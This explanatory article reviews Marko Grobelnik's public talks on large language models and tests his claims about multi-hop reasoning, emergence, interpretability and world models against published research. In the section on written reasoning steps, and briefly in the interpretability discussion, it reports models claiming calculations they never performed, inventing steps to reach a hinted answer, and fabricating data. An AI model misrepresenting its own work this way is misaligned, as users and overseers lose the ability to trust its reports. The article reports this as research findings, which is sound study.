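# Marko Grobelnik's public talks on the state of AI, large language models and generative AI

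## Who is Marko Grobelnik, and what record have his talks left?

Marko Grobelnik is a Slovenian researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) who co-leads the Department for Artificial Intelligence at the Jožef Stefan Institute, a public research institute in Ljubljana. He also runs a company, Quintelligence, and represents Slovenia in several international bodies that work on AI policy. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has regularly given talks and commentary on the state of AI, in Slovene and in English. His talks cover why large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, work so well, why he finds their reasoning weak, and what researchers would have to add to them. In his 2026 appearances, he spends more time on robots, jobs and the rivalry between the United States and China.

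### Roles and interests

Grobelnik was lecturing on computers and text long before ChatGPT. His entry in SICRIS, Slovenia's national register of researchers, lists 49 of his lectures on the video site VideoLectures. Many concern text mining (finding patterns in large collections of documents) or the semantic web (an effort to label web content so that machines can interpret it), and a fair number explain how to win European research funding. In 2008 he gave a talk titled *How much are Computers able to Understand text?*, a title that would also fit several of his recent talks. The register lists him in a half-time post at the institute, starting on 1 March 1997, with the grade of professional or technical associate. The grade is an employment category and a poor measure of his output, since the Scopus database links 87 publications to him, with 1,588 citations.

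According to the conference programme for Grobelnik's *Future AI Challenges requiring HPC* (2024), he also co-founded several start-ups and IRCAI, an international AI research centre that works under UNESCO. He represents Slovenia in the AI expert network of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Council of Europe's committee on AI, NATO's review board for data and AI, and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence. According to the same biography, he has worked on more than 100 international research projects.

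Some of these roles, most plainly the one at Quintelligence, give him a stake in what he talks about. The organisers of the Bled eConference introduced the firm as a specialist in complex AI tasks "for the commercial world" when they announced his June 2023 keynote, *ChatGPT to solve hard AI tasks*. The keynote's subject was therefore close to his company's line of business.

His policy work raises a milder version of the same problem. The OECD's speaker profile *Marko Grobelnik* lists his laboratory as the core technical partner of the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a website that tracks AI research, investment and regulation around the world. He spent much of his January 2025 talk in Oslo presenting that observatory and the OECD's definitions and principles. As an insider, he knows this material well but has little reason to criticize it.

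In October 2026 Grobelnik spoke at an event held by one of the Jožef Stefan Institute's clients, the Slovenian Sovereign Holding (SDH), which manages the state's shareholdings. According to the news column on the institute's *Architecture* page, the institute was the event's expert partner, and Blaž Kažič presented a generative AI system it had built for SDH. Grobelnik has also backed a government plan for a national AI platform. The institute's *Strategic Access to AI* (2025) reports his view that the platform would make it easier for start-ups and researchers to begin work with AI, and he belongs to both groups.

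These interests mostly incline him to rate AI's abilities highly and to see access to it as important. They do not explain the sceptical half of his talks, where he lists what language models lack. Any bias in that half is probably intellectual, since he thinks the models need explicit knowledge that people can read, and such knowledge was a main subject of his research for many years before ChatGPT.

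### Language models and what ChatGPT changed

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers train it on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. For any stretch of text, it produces a probability for every token that could follow.

The VSC, the Flemish supercomputing centre, illustrates this with code in its teaching slides. After "for (i", the example model gives a probability of 59% to an equals sign, 22% to the word "in", 4% to a semicolon and 1% to "cow". During training, the text itself supplies the correct next token. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The loss is about 0.53 if the next token is the equals sign and about 4.6 if it is "cow". The training program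 then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and moves on to the next piece of text. Training text can be very large. Ivison (2026), in *Language Model Post-Training*, cites Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens.

Nobody writes rules of grammar or arithmetic into the network, but some tokens are hard to predict without them. A model is better at finishing "The word for pretty in Spanish is" if it has learned some Spanish, and better at continuing "3 + 8 + 4 =" if it can add. Both examples come from the VSC slides, which also link a falling loss to better scores on benchmark tests. Grobelnik keeps returning in his slides to the question of how much reasoning a model can acquire this way, and how much only resembles reasoning.

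The trained model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word and adding it to the text. It adds "a" to "She is", then "coder" to "She is a", and continues until it predicts a signal to stop.

A model with only this first stage of training, known as pre-training, is what Ivison calls "good autocomplete". It continues a text and may well answer a question with more questions. Course slides from UCLA Anderson, the business school of the University of California, Los Angeles, set out the steps by which OpenAI got from there to ChatGPT:

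- GPT-3, of May 2020, had pre-training alone.
- InstructGPT, of January 2022, added two further stages. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate good example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and the training rewards the sort they prefer.
- ChatGPT, of November 2022, used the same kind of training and applied it to dialogue.

Generative AI is the wider term, for AI that produces text, images, sound, video or code. Grobelnik's first lecture on the subject in this period was titled *Generative AI – Dall-E, Make-A-Video, MusicLM, Alpha Code, ChatGPT*. The first four systems make pictures, video clips, music and computer programs, respectively.

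So the basic technique was at least two and a half years old when the public first used it. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, said in *Govor predsednice Republike Slovenije Nataše Pirc Musar na odprtju razstave* (2026), her speech opening an exhibition on AI in Slovenia in April 2026, that AI seems to have entered people's lives almost overnight, although the country's own tradition in the field goes back half a century. According to the Jožef Stefan Institute's account of a 2026 panel, Grobelnik said the real technological break came only in the last three years, when AI moved out of the background of digital services and became a tool that anyone can use directly. His point about direct use describes November 2022 better than his point about a technological break. ChatGPT then mainly offered access, through a chat window that anyone could use in ordinary language, and relied on training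 methods that OpenAI had already applied in InstructGPT. The large technical gains came over the following years, while Grobelnik was lecturing.

### The talks from 2023 to 2026

That makes dates important, because a statement about what language models cannot do may be fair when made but out of date a few months later. Grobelnik made the point himself at a round table at the end of 2023: "The things we can do today could not have been done a month ago."

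The series begins on 15 March 2023 with the lecture on generative AI, which he gave during Brain Week, an annual programme of the Slovenian neuroscience society SiNAPSA. The date and the title come from the University of Primorska's *Spletni seminarji in predavanja o ChatGPT na splošno in v visokem šolstvu*, a list of online lectures about ChatGPT for university staff. The list does not summarise the lecture, so it shows which systems he covered but not what he concluded about them.

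The Bled keynote followed in June. In their announcement, the organisers promised "less-known features" of ChatGPT, including several kinds of reasoning and set-ups in which many copies of the program work together. Such announcements are written before the event, so this one shows what Grobelnik thought worth discussing in the spring of 2023, but not how well he thought ChatGPT performed.

Two notices probably describe the same event at the end of that year. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *Roundtable at Faculty of Arts, University of Ljubljana* is undated, but it describes a discussion of where things stand "a year after the 'boom'" and lists language models, computer vision, art, copyright and human rights as topics. In *A year after ChatGPT launch, benefits and pitfalls abound*, the Slovenian Press Agency (STA) reported on 21 December, just over a year after ChatGPT's launch, on its own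 round table. Grobelnik spoke there alongside a computer-vision researcher, the art director of a gallery, a professor of law and a philosopher from the Faculty of Arts, a panel that closely matches the institute's topics. STA does not name the venue, so the match is likely but not certain. The quotation above comes from STA's report, a rare case of an independent reporter quoting Grobelnik's spoken words.

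The fullest statement of his views is *Future AI Challenges requiring HPC* (high-performance computing, or supercomputing). According to the conference programme, he gave the talk on Thursday 5 December 2024 at 10:35, in a 25-minute slot at the SLING Days, the meeting of Slovenia's national supercomputing network. It was part of a session on supercomputing for industry. The slides are consistent with that date, since they use a *New York Times* article from August 2024 as an example.

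Six weeks later, on 15 January 2025, Grobelnik spoke in Oslo. *OECD AI Policy Framework & Some Thoughts on AI* (Grobelnik, 2025) repeats the five research challenges from the December talk almost word for word. The first challenge, however, changed from "multi-hop reasoning", which means chaining inferences so that each uses the result of the one before, to "advanced reasoning capabilities". He also added a slide naming reasoning as the likely main topic of 2025. This shift would be easy to miss if the talks were dated only by year.

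Grobelnik made both sets of slides himself, so they are the best evidence in the record of what he thinks. But slides are prompts for a speaker, and he may have qualified a bullet point such as "LLMs cannot do multi-hop reasoning" when he said it aloud. Much of the text is also not his. The Oslo slides reproduce long passages of OECD documents, and several slides in *Future AI Challenges requiring HPC* are filled with definitions that a language model wrote in response to his prompts, in the logic programming language Prolog. Those definitions are evidence of what the model could do in 2024 and of what Grobelnik found worth showing.

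From the end of 2025 the record includes many more appearances, nearly all of which survive as short English summaries on his own department's website. The notices of a podcast and of a comment on computer chips are in the Jožef Stefan Institute's archive for January 2026, and the notice of a conference in Paris is in its archive for March 2026. Most of the others can be dated only roughly, from the order of posts in the institute's news list. Where the table gives a month or "by", the date is that of the notice, and the event may have been a little earlier.

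| Date | Appearance | What the department's summary preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Press article on the year in AI | One remark, on regulation |
| By 30 December 2025 | Interview with the news site Siol.net | Several views, in paraphrase |
| January 2026 | AIDEA podcast, episode 208, with Klemen Selakovič | Title and theme only |
| January 2026 | Press comment on Nvidia's H200 chip | A general comment |
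| March 2026 | Conference on safe and ethical AI at UNESCO, Paris | The topics he stressed |
| Between March and September 2026 | Comments on football, on Slovenia in 2061 and on Chinese chips | One or two points from each |
| By September 2026 | Panel at the Draga study days, near Trieste | His main points, in paraphrase |
| By September 2026 | Comment for the newspaper *Delo* on losing control of AI | The question, without his answer |
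| From 29 September 2026 | Television series *Krasni novi um* ("Brave New Mind") | Two predictions and a remark on the best models |
| 21 October 2026 | SDH event on AI and business, Ljubljana | An outline of his argument |

These summaries are the weakest of the sources that report any of his views. For the press pieces, Grobelnik spoke to a journalist, the journalist chose what to print in Slovene, and the department then condensed the article in English, so even the quoted phrases are translations of what the journalist printed. The department is also writing warmly about one of its own leaders, whom the Jožef Stefan Institute summaries call "a leading expert" and "a global expert". The summaries are enough to establish that he holds a view, but not his exact wording or any doubts he attached to it. The *Delo* item is the most frustrating because it concerns the risk of losing control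 over AI, the subject on which a careful answer from him would be most valuable.

Recordings would settle many such points. The lectures on VideoLectures don't help, because the latest dated one is from 2012. Grobelnik appears in the television series, and he speaks in the podcast, a conversation about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), robots and the global race to build them. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *The Global AI Race* announces the podcast in two sentences.

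## What do the talks say language models can and cannot do?

Grobelnik promised more for ChatGPT's reasoning in 2023 than he granted to any language model in 2024. Bled eConference's *Keynote Speaker Announcement* (2023) lists five kinds of reasoning that he planned to cover, without defining them. In their usual senses they are:

- **Deductive:** drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true.
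- **Inductive:** inferring a general rule from particular cases.
- **Abductive:** choosing the explanation that best fits what one has observed.
- **Causal:** working out what brings about what, and what would happen if something changed.
- **Commonsense:** filling in everyday knowledge that nobody bothers to state.

Eighteen months later, in the 2024 slides for his supercomputing talk, Grobelnik summed up current AI as "smart retrieval with weak reasoning capabilities". This is compatible with the earlier announcement, which lists kinds of reasoning but doesn't say how well ChatGPT performs them. In the slides, he wrote that what models do in place of chained reasoning is "often useful" but not systematic. He probably held both views at once, since the same slides show him using a language model to write logical definitions. He may also have become less enthusiastic about the models in between,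 but no surviving source shows it.

### The argument in the slides

Grobelnik attributes what language models can now do to "scale", meaning the amount of data and computing. He calls the gains a big surprise, because researchers had not known how much knowledge they could extract this way. A model trained on so much text has absorbed a vast number of inferences that people once wrote down, and it can answer a new question by its similarity to old ones. He thinks most of what language models do is this kind of analogical reasoning, which looks like more general reasoning when there is enough text to draw on.

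For contrast, he shows a video clip of Sherlock Holmes, who combines his observations with what he already knows and reasons his way to something nobody has told him. By the definitions above, Holmes's famous deductions are mostly abductions. According to the slide, language models cannot do this kind of multi-hop reasoning "unless multi-hop inferences appear in the training data". They also lack a world model, an explicit representation of the things around them and how those things relate.

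For example, reasoning out how to complete the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" takes two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Texas appears in neither the question nor the answer, so someone who reasons it out has to supply it. But a model could also write "Austin" without getting to Texas if its training text included that sentence, or just many pages that mention Dallas and Austin together. A correct answer is therefore little proof that the model reasoned. The "unless" clause makes Grobelnik's claim hard to refute from a model's answers alone, because a sceptic can credit almost any success to something in the training text.

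He cares about multi-hop reasoning mainly as a way to make discoveries. In both the supercomputing and Oslo talks, he showed a grid that sorts methods by whether people already know the phenomenon under study and whether they can interpret the model of it. A person gives the machine its representation in the top row, while in the bottom row the machine creates its own to optimise the solution.

| | Phenomena people know | Phenomena people do not yet know |
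|---|---|---|
| **Models people can interpret** | Traditional statistics, traditional AI, logical reasoning | Advanced statistics, unsupervised AI such as anomaly detection |
| **Models people cannot interpret** | Modern AI since 2010, including deep neural networks and transformers | AI to come, such as multi-hop reasoning and online reinforcement learning |

Grobelnik puts multi-hop reasoning in the last cell because he thinks knowledge grows in small steps, as people join a new observation to old knowledge and test the result. A machine that could take many such steps quickly might reach concepts far from anything people know today, whereas a machine that retrieves stays close to what people have already written.

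### Can a model join two facts by itself?

The slide doesn't specify whether the model may write out its steps, known as a chain of thought, and the answer depends heavily on this. A model that first writes "Dallas is in Texas" then has "Texas" in its input and only needs to recall the state's capital. It is much harder for a model to answer immediately, because it has to do both steps inside its network.

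In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested both cases with invented facts, to rule out prior exposure. They further trained four models, including GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs, the training also included the combined question (in which city was Russ's spouse born?), so that the models could learn what such a chain looks like. For the other 243, the training included only the separate facts.

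The models learned the separate facts. With written steps, they could combine facts from the 243 pairs, although no text had joined those facts before. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The researchers stored the first fact in one model's earlier layers and the second in its later ones, the order in which the network would need them, but this made no difference. Accuracy rose above zero when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the same prompt. So far this fits Grobelnik's claim well, at least for unwritten reasoning, because the models could combine facts that a text had already put together.

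The last experiment in the series, in which Balesni and colleagues invented only one of the two facts, had a different result. For example, they trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on the invented fact that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions that combined this with the real history of Scala, which the model had learned in its original training. No document connects her with Scala's creator. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly without writing out any steps. It recalled the real fact only about 65% of the time, so its score was very roughly a third of what perfect chaining would have given. This shows that the model can sometimes combine facts without writing out the steps, but not that it does so systematically. The researchers do not know why one real fact makes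 such a difference.

Other work shows the same unevenness. The test set in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* leaves out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models made 80% of the connections when the unstated middle step was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. A general ability to chain facts should not depend so much on what the facts are about.

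There is also some evidence for Grobelnik's "unless" clause. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models from scratch on chains of two, three and four hops. The models learned to complete the chains in a single pass, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops. So examples of chaining do teach models to chain, but a model with no other way to do it soon needs a prohibitive amount of data as the chains get longer.

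### Looking for Texas inside the model

All these studies infer the middle step from the answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for it directly, using the Dallas sentence and Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million "features", internal patterns that often correspond to an idea a person can name. They then traced which features influenced which others in producing the answer. One path led from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin.

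The replacement only approximates the original model, so the researchers checked the path by intervening in the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching sentence about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento", which memorising "Austin" alone would not explain. They also found a shortcut running alongside the two-step path, so both the retrieval that Grobelnik describes and the chaining that he rules out contributed to the answer.

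Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024, two months before Grobelnik's supercomputing talk, so his statement was already too strong when he made it, although the evidence against it was not published until March 2025. One traced sentence is also weak evidence for a general claim. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, and report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

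*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from Anthropic, followed with a larger test in July 2026. The researchers developed a technique that finds, for each token in a model's vocabulary, the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that token later. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" appears partway through the network. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They made similar swaps on 50 prompts that each required an unstated middle step, and the answer changed to match the new step in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

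The "spider" pattern might already contain some of the pattern for "8", in which case the swap would supply the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the middle step before it has computed the answer.

*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language account of this work, also describes the effect of removing the most active of these patterns. The model still wrote fluently and extracted facts from passages about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. This looks much like Grobelnik's division between retrieval and reasoning, except that the model can do both.

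### How much better have models become?

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) provides the best evidence on progress. Greenblatt asked a range of models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and required an immediate answer. He built the questions from real facts that seemed unlikely to have appeared together in training data, and made sure that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

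| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three months before the Bled keynote. For a model of that generation, answering immediately, "cannot do multi-hop reasoning" is a fair but slightly exaggerated summary. It is wrong for Gemini 3 Pro, though no model did much better than chance at four hops. The two newer models got these scores with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question, which contain no information but give the network more room to compute. This padding raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60%. Greenblatt also says there is a small chance that Gemini's scores are too high, because he could not turn off its written reasoning and relied on the service to show when the model had used it.

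Leo Gao, another researcher, made a similar prediction to Grobelnik's. In January 2023, Gao predicted that models would continue to struggle to combine facts without writing out the steps, and proposed a test for 2026 that asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, two leading models of the same period, both got it right 128 times out of 128. A harder version adds one step by asking for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini got this right 80% of the time, and Opus 4.5 never did.

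His complaint that model reasoning is not systematic has therefore held up better than his "cannot", but linking facts may not be the main weakness. When Greenblatt kept to facts that he thought were better known, Claude Opus 4 answered 52% of the two-hop questions correctly instead of 31%, though Gemini 3 Pro's score fell slightly. Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 a table of possible answers for each hop, so it didn't have to recall any facts, and repeated the problem and the tables. It then answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions, while still answering immediately. Matching entries in a table is an easy kind of reasoning, but recalling the facts seems to have limited the model more than linking them, whereas Grobelnik's slides credit the models with smart retrieval and weak reasoning.

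### When the model writes out its steps

Grobelnik's claim is much weaker when models can write out their steps, and few people need them to answer without doing so. The clearest example is the invented facts about Russ and Hay, which the models mostly combined correctly once they could write down the middle step. Balesni and colleagues suspect that this step is where immediate answers fail. In training, the network learns to output "Hay" when it reads about Russ's marriage. To get from there to the birthplace, it needs "Hay" as an input, and the internal pattern that produces the name as an output may not work as an input. Writing the name down avoids this problem because the model then reads it like any other word.

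Grobelnik could reply that the training data did contain multi-hop inferences, because the models had seen 450 worked examples of the same form. But those examples were about other people, and the models applied the pattern to facts that no training example had combined. If his "unless" clause covers this case, his claim rules out little, since ordinary text contains many worked chains of reasoning that a model can learn from.

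His grid also has no place for a model whose written steps are readable but whose network is opaque. He put multi-hop AI in the row of things people cannot interpret, but a chain of thought is ordinary text that anyone can read.

His remark that models mimic reasoning is more convincing here, because the written steps are not always the ones that produced the answer. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude for a result that required the square root of 0.64, and found that the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64, was also present inside the network. But when they asked for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily work out, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation and they found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to supply steps that would lead to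 that answer.

### Does anyone know why language models work?

The second of the five research challenges in Grobelnik's slides is to understand why generative AI works. He calls language models black boxes and says their creators can say only that more data and more processing give better results. He identifies emergent behaviour as the main puzzle, citing *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

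*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 reply by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a task needs a ten-token answer and counts only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. On a graph, the ability seems to appear suddenly, although the model has improved smoothly. With a measure that gives partial credit, much of the jump disappears.

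This weakens Grobelnik's statement that emergence boosts quality in a non-linear way, since the non-linearity may come from how quality is measured. His wider point is less affected. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so abilities that people can use may arrive suddenly even if the underlying improvement is gradual. A smooth curve also doesn't explain why predicting text should teach a model arithmetic.

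He also reports some progress in understanding what happens inside the models. According to his slide, Anthropic extracted "3M latent concepts" from Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. The post he links, Anthropic's *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), mentions only millions. The technical paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), gives specific figures, but none is 3 million. The researchers trained three sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal state from a few active features out of a large set.

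| Features in the autoencoder | Share that were "dead" | Features left, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

A dead feature is one that never became active over a sample of ten million tokens. His figure may come from the 2.7 million live features in the middle row, but that is a guess. The bigger problem is with counting concepts at all, because the researchers chose the size of each autoencoder before training it, so the totals largely reflect their settings and computing budget. Anthropic says that the features are a small subset of the concepts the model has learned, and that finding the full set this way would cost too much.

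Grobelnik is right about what the features do. Amplifying one steers the model, and when the researchers did this with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude said that it was the bridge. He also shows their map of the features around "inner conflict", which include relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances and the phrase "catch-22". Anthropic suggests that Claude's skill with analogies may come from related ideas being close together in this way. If so, this closeness might explain the analogical reasoning that he thinks models mostly do, and he could have said more about it.

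Interpretability research has since moved from listing concepts to following them through a computation. In 2025, Anthropic reported that this took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words, and that even then the method captured only a fraction of what the model had computed. With the 2026 technique, researchers can read a list of words at each layer, and they have used it to catch a model fabricating data. Outside researchers commented on that work (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), and one of them reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights. The technique still covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and the patterns it finds account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

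Researchers can sometimes find the steps a model took to reach a particular short answer, and change them, so Grobelnik's 2024 remark that "we don't understand why" is now too sweeping for that question. They can explain much less about his original question, which was why training on text at this scale produces such steps at all.

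## What does he think must be added to language models?

In his supercomputing slides, Grobelnik proposes solving the black box problem by giving language models the explicit world model he thinks they lack. People could read this world model, and it would cover both how things relate and how they change. Without one, he writes, the machine "does not understand the world".

That doesn't follow, because a network could learn how its environment works and store that knowledge in a form nobody can read. Grobelnik partly allows for this, since he describes the inside of a language model as a huge network of interleaved probabilistic concepts. He proposes extracting some of those concepts in readable form.

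### Digital twins, Cyc and small world models

One of his two examples of an explicit world model is a digital twin, a virtual copy of a physical object or system that combines live sensor readings with a background model of how the thing works. With a twin of a water pump, for instance, an engineer could ask why the pressure has fallen or what would happen if the pump ran faster.

The other example is Cyc, a database of common sense that Douglas Lenat and his colleagues began writing by hand in 1984. Grobelnik shows a map of a small part of it, which includes concepts such as "going for a walk" and "stabbing someone". The map also shows that Earth is a planet and that planets are a kind of celestial body. From these two facts, software can work out that Earth is a celestial body and show the steps.

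Digital twins and Cyc both take a lot of work to build. Engineers have to make a separate twin for each system, and people have to write down common knowledge for Cyc. Grobelnik wants the language model to write small, "local" world models on request, which takes almost no work. But these models would lack the checks that make his two examples trustworthy, since sensors correct a digital twin and human editors correct Cyc.

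### A motive for buying Activision

He demonstrates the idea in Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of facts and rules. He first asked a language model for a Prolog definition of "having a motive to do something", built from simple conditions and, where possible, from the vocabulary of OpenCyc, a free version of Cyc. He then asked for a "rich" definition of a company having a motive to acquire another company. A much simpler rule of this kind, as an illustration, could be:

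```prolog
motive_to_acquire(Buyer, Target) :-
    competes_in(Buyer, Market),
    lacks(Buyer, Asset),
    valuable_in(Asset, Market),
    owns(Target, Asset).
```

Capitalized words are variables, `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". In English, the rule is that a buyer has a motive to acquire a target if the buyer competes in some market and lacks an asset that is valuable there, and the target owns that asset.

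Next, Grobelnik took a January 2024 article from the trade magazine *The Drum*. It is mostly about Microsoft laying off 1,900 gaming staff three months after completing its $68.7 billion purchase of Activision Blizzard. Further down, it explains the purchase. Microsoft mainly made consoles, while Sony and Nintendo also had their own studios, and Activision owned games such as Call of Duty and Candy Crush.

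The last step is to "ground" the article in the definition, which means matching what the article reports to the rule's conditions. For the short rule above, this would produce four facts:

```prolog
competes_in(microsoft, gaming).
lacks(microsoft, popular_games).
valuable_in(popular_games, gaming).
owns(activision_blizzard, popular_games).
```

A user can now enter the query `motive_to_acquire(microsoft, Who)`. Prolog searches for a fact that fits the first condition and finds that the market is gaming. Keeping that value, it finds an asset that satisfies the next two conditions and identifies Activision Blizzard as its owner. If the user deletes any of the four facts, the search fails. Grobelnik finds this kind of systematic chaining missing in language models. It also lets anyone see which facts the conclusion rests on.

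However, Prolog draws its conclusion without checking whether the facts are true. The second fact is an exaggeration, because Microsoft had owned Minecraft, one of the best-selling games ever, since 2014. A reader can spot the mistake because the line is readable, which is an advantage over a black box.

### Hamlet and jet lag

In a second demonstration, Grobelnik turned Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" soliloquy into Prolog rules and applied them to news articles. The rules are broad. "Surrenders", for example, has five definitions, including giving up after a struggle, accepting one's fate and handing over control, and meeting any one of them is enough.

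The first article, from the *New York Times*, was about President Biden's retirement. One condition for "existential uncertainty" is that the person questions the afterlife, which Hamlet certainly does. According to the generated answer, Biden also meets this condition, with "future impact" and "legacy" as the evidence.

The second article was about preventing jet lag. Travellers met all 13 conditions on the slide, including seeking meaning, facing a crisis and confronting absurdity. Eating or sleeping at unusual times counted as challenging societal norms.

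Grobelnik calls this "seeing the world through the eyes of Hamlet", so he may have wanted a far-fetched reading. But he uses the same procedure in the acquisition example, where the answer is supposed to reveal something about Microsoft. If a language model both writes the conditions and determines what counts as meeting them, it can make almost any article fit, so a good fit is no evidence. He could have tested this with articles that ought to fail, such as one about a company that turned down a takeover because it saw no benefit.

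Prolog also contributes little to the Hamlet examples. The Biden slide repeats the rule with his name filled in, but gives only one of the facts needed to prove it: that he is a conscious being. The jet-lag answer is a list of explanations in English. Prolog could not derive either conclusion from what is on the slides, so the demonstration lacks the derivation that would justify using logic.

Researchers have since run into the same problem with translating ordinary language into logic, which they call autoformalization. In the legal reasoning tests of *Know Your Limits* (2026), language models were more accurate than a separate logic solver when both worked from formal versions of a text, partly because the models relied on assumptions the text did not support. The solver often left the same conclusions unproven. The main bottleneck was the translation into logic.

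*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) proposes a check that Grobelnik could have used. A model translates a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a solver tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. A rule could still pass if the model made the same mistake twice. Among rules from Texas transport and wildlife law, those that failed had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from their original meaning as those that passed.

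His basic idea of combining a language model with Prolog has held up better than his examples. *DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over rules, cites a study by Jurayj and colleagues in which adding a Prolog solver improved language models' reasoning about statutes. But legislators had already written the rules in that study, whereas Grobelnik's model generated its own.

### Do language models have world models of their own?

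Researchers use "world model" for so many things, from video generators to learned simulators, that *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". Grobelnik is right that language models contain nothing like Cyc. His claim that they don't understand the world depends on whether they learn how an environment works and can use that knowledge for new tasks.

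In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. It learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them.

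If the network had been using Newton's mechanics to predict orbits, it should have learned this easily, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers used software to find a formula that fit the predictions, they got a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples, such as cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). A simple comparison method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to the right law every time.

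Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a small version of the test, with ten known forces for each of five solar systems, and most of the results were poor. These models were trained on plenty of text about Newton's law, but the prompt did not tell them that the numbers were forces, so they may have failed to recognise the problem.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that a transformer can learn the mechanics if the inputs and training are different. When the network could see the last 100 positions, it represented the shape of the ellipse, which is how Kepler described orbits. When it could see only the last two, it represented Newton's force almost exactly. Two positions are enough because they give the planet's location and velocity. But the researchers had to restrict the network to get the Newtonian result, and the ellipse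 version made better long-range predictions, so good predictions are weak evidence of understanding, as Grobelnik suspects.

Orbits are very different from language, and the evidence from language models is more mixed. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and showed models a sequence made by moving at random from each word to a neighbouring one. The open models' internal representations of the words came to mirror the grid. Yet these models struggled to use those representations to work out a rule such as "two steps down" from examples and apply it to a new word. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning, had some success when the words lay along a line, but did very badly on grids.

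Both Gemini models scored at or near the maximum when the researchers wrote the coordinates into the prompt, but far lower when the models had to infer the map. This comparison supports Grobelnik's proposal better than his own demonstrations do.

The evidence gives less support to his diagnosis. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, put worked examples from other grids, with the words in different places, before the question, and performance improved in nine models. The internal map of the grid was no more accurate than before, but erasing it harmed the answers more, which suggests that the models had begun to rely on it. So the models already had a small world model before they saw the examples, but mostly failed to use it.

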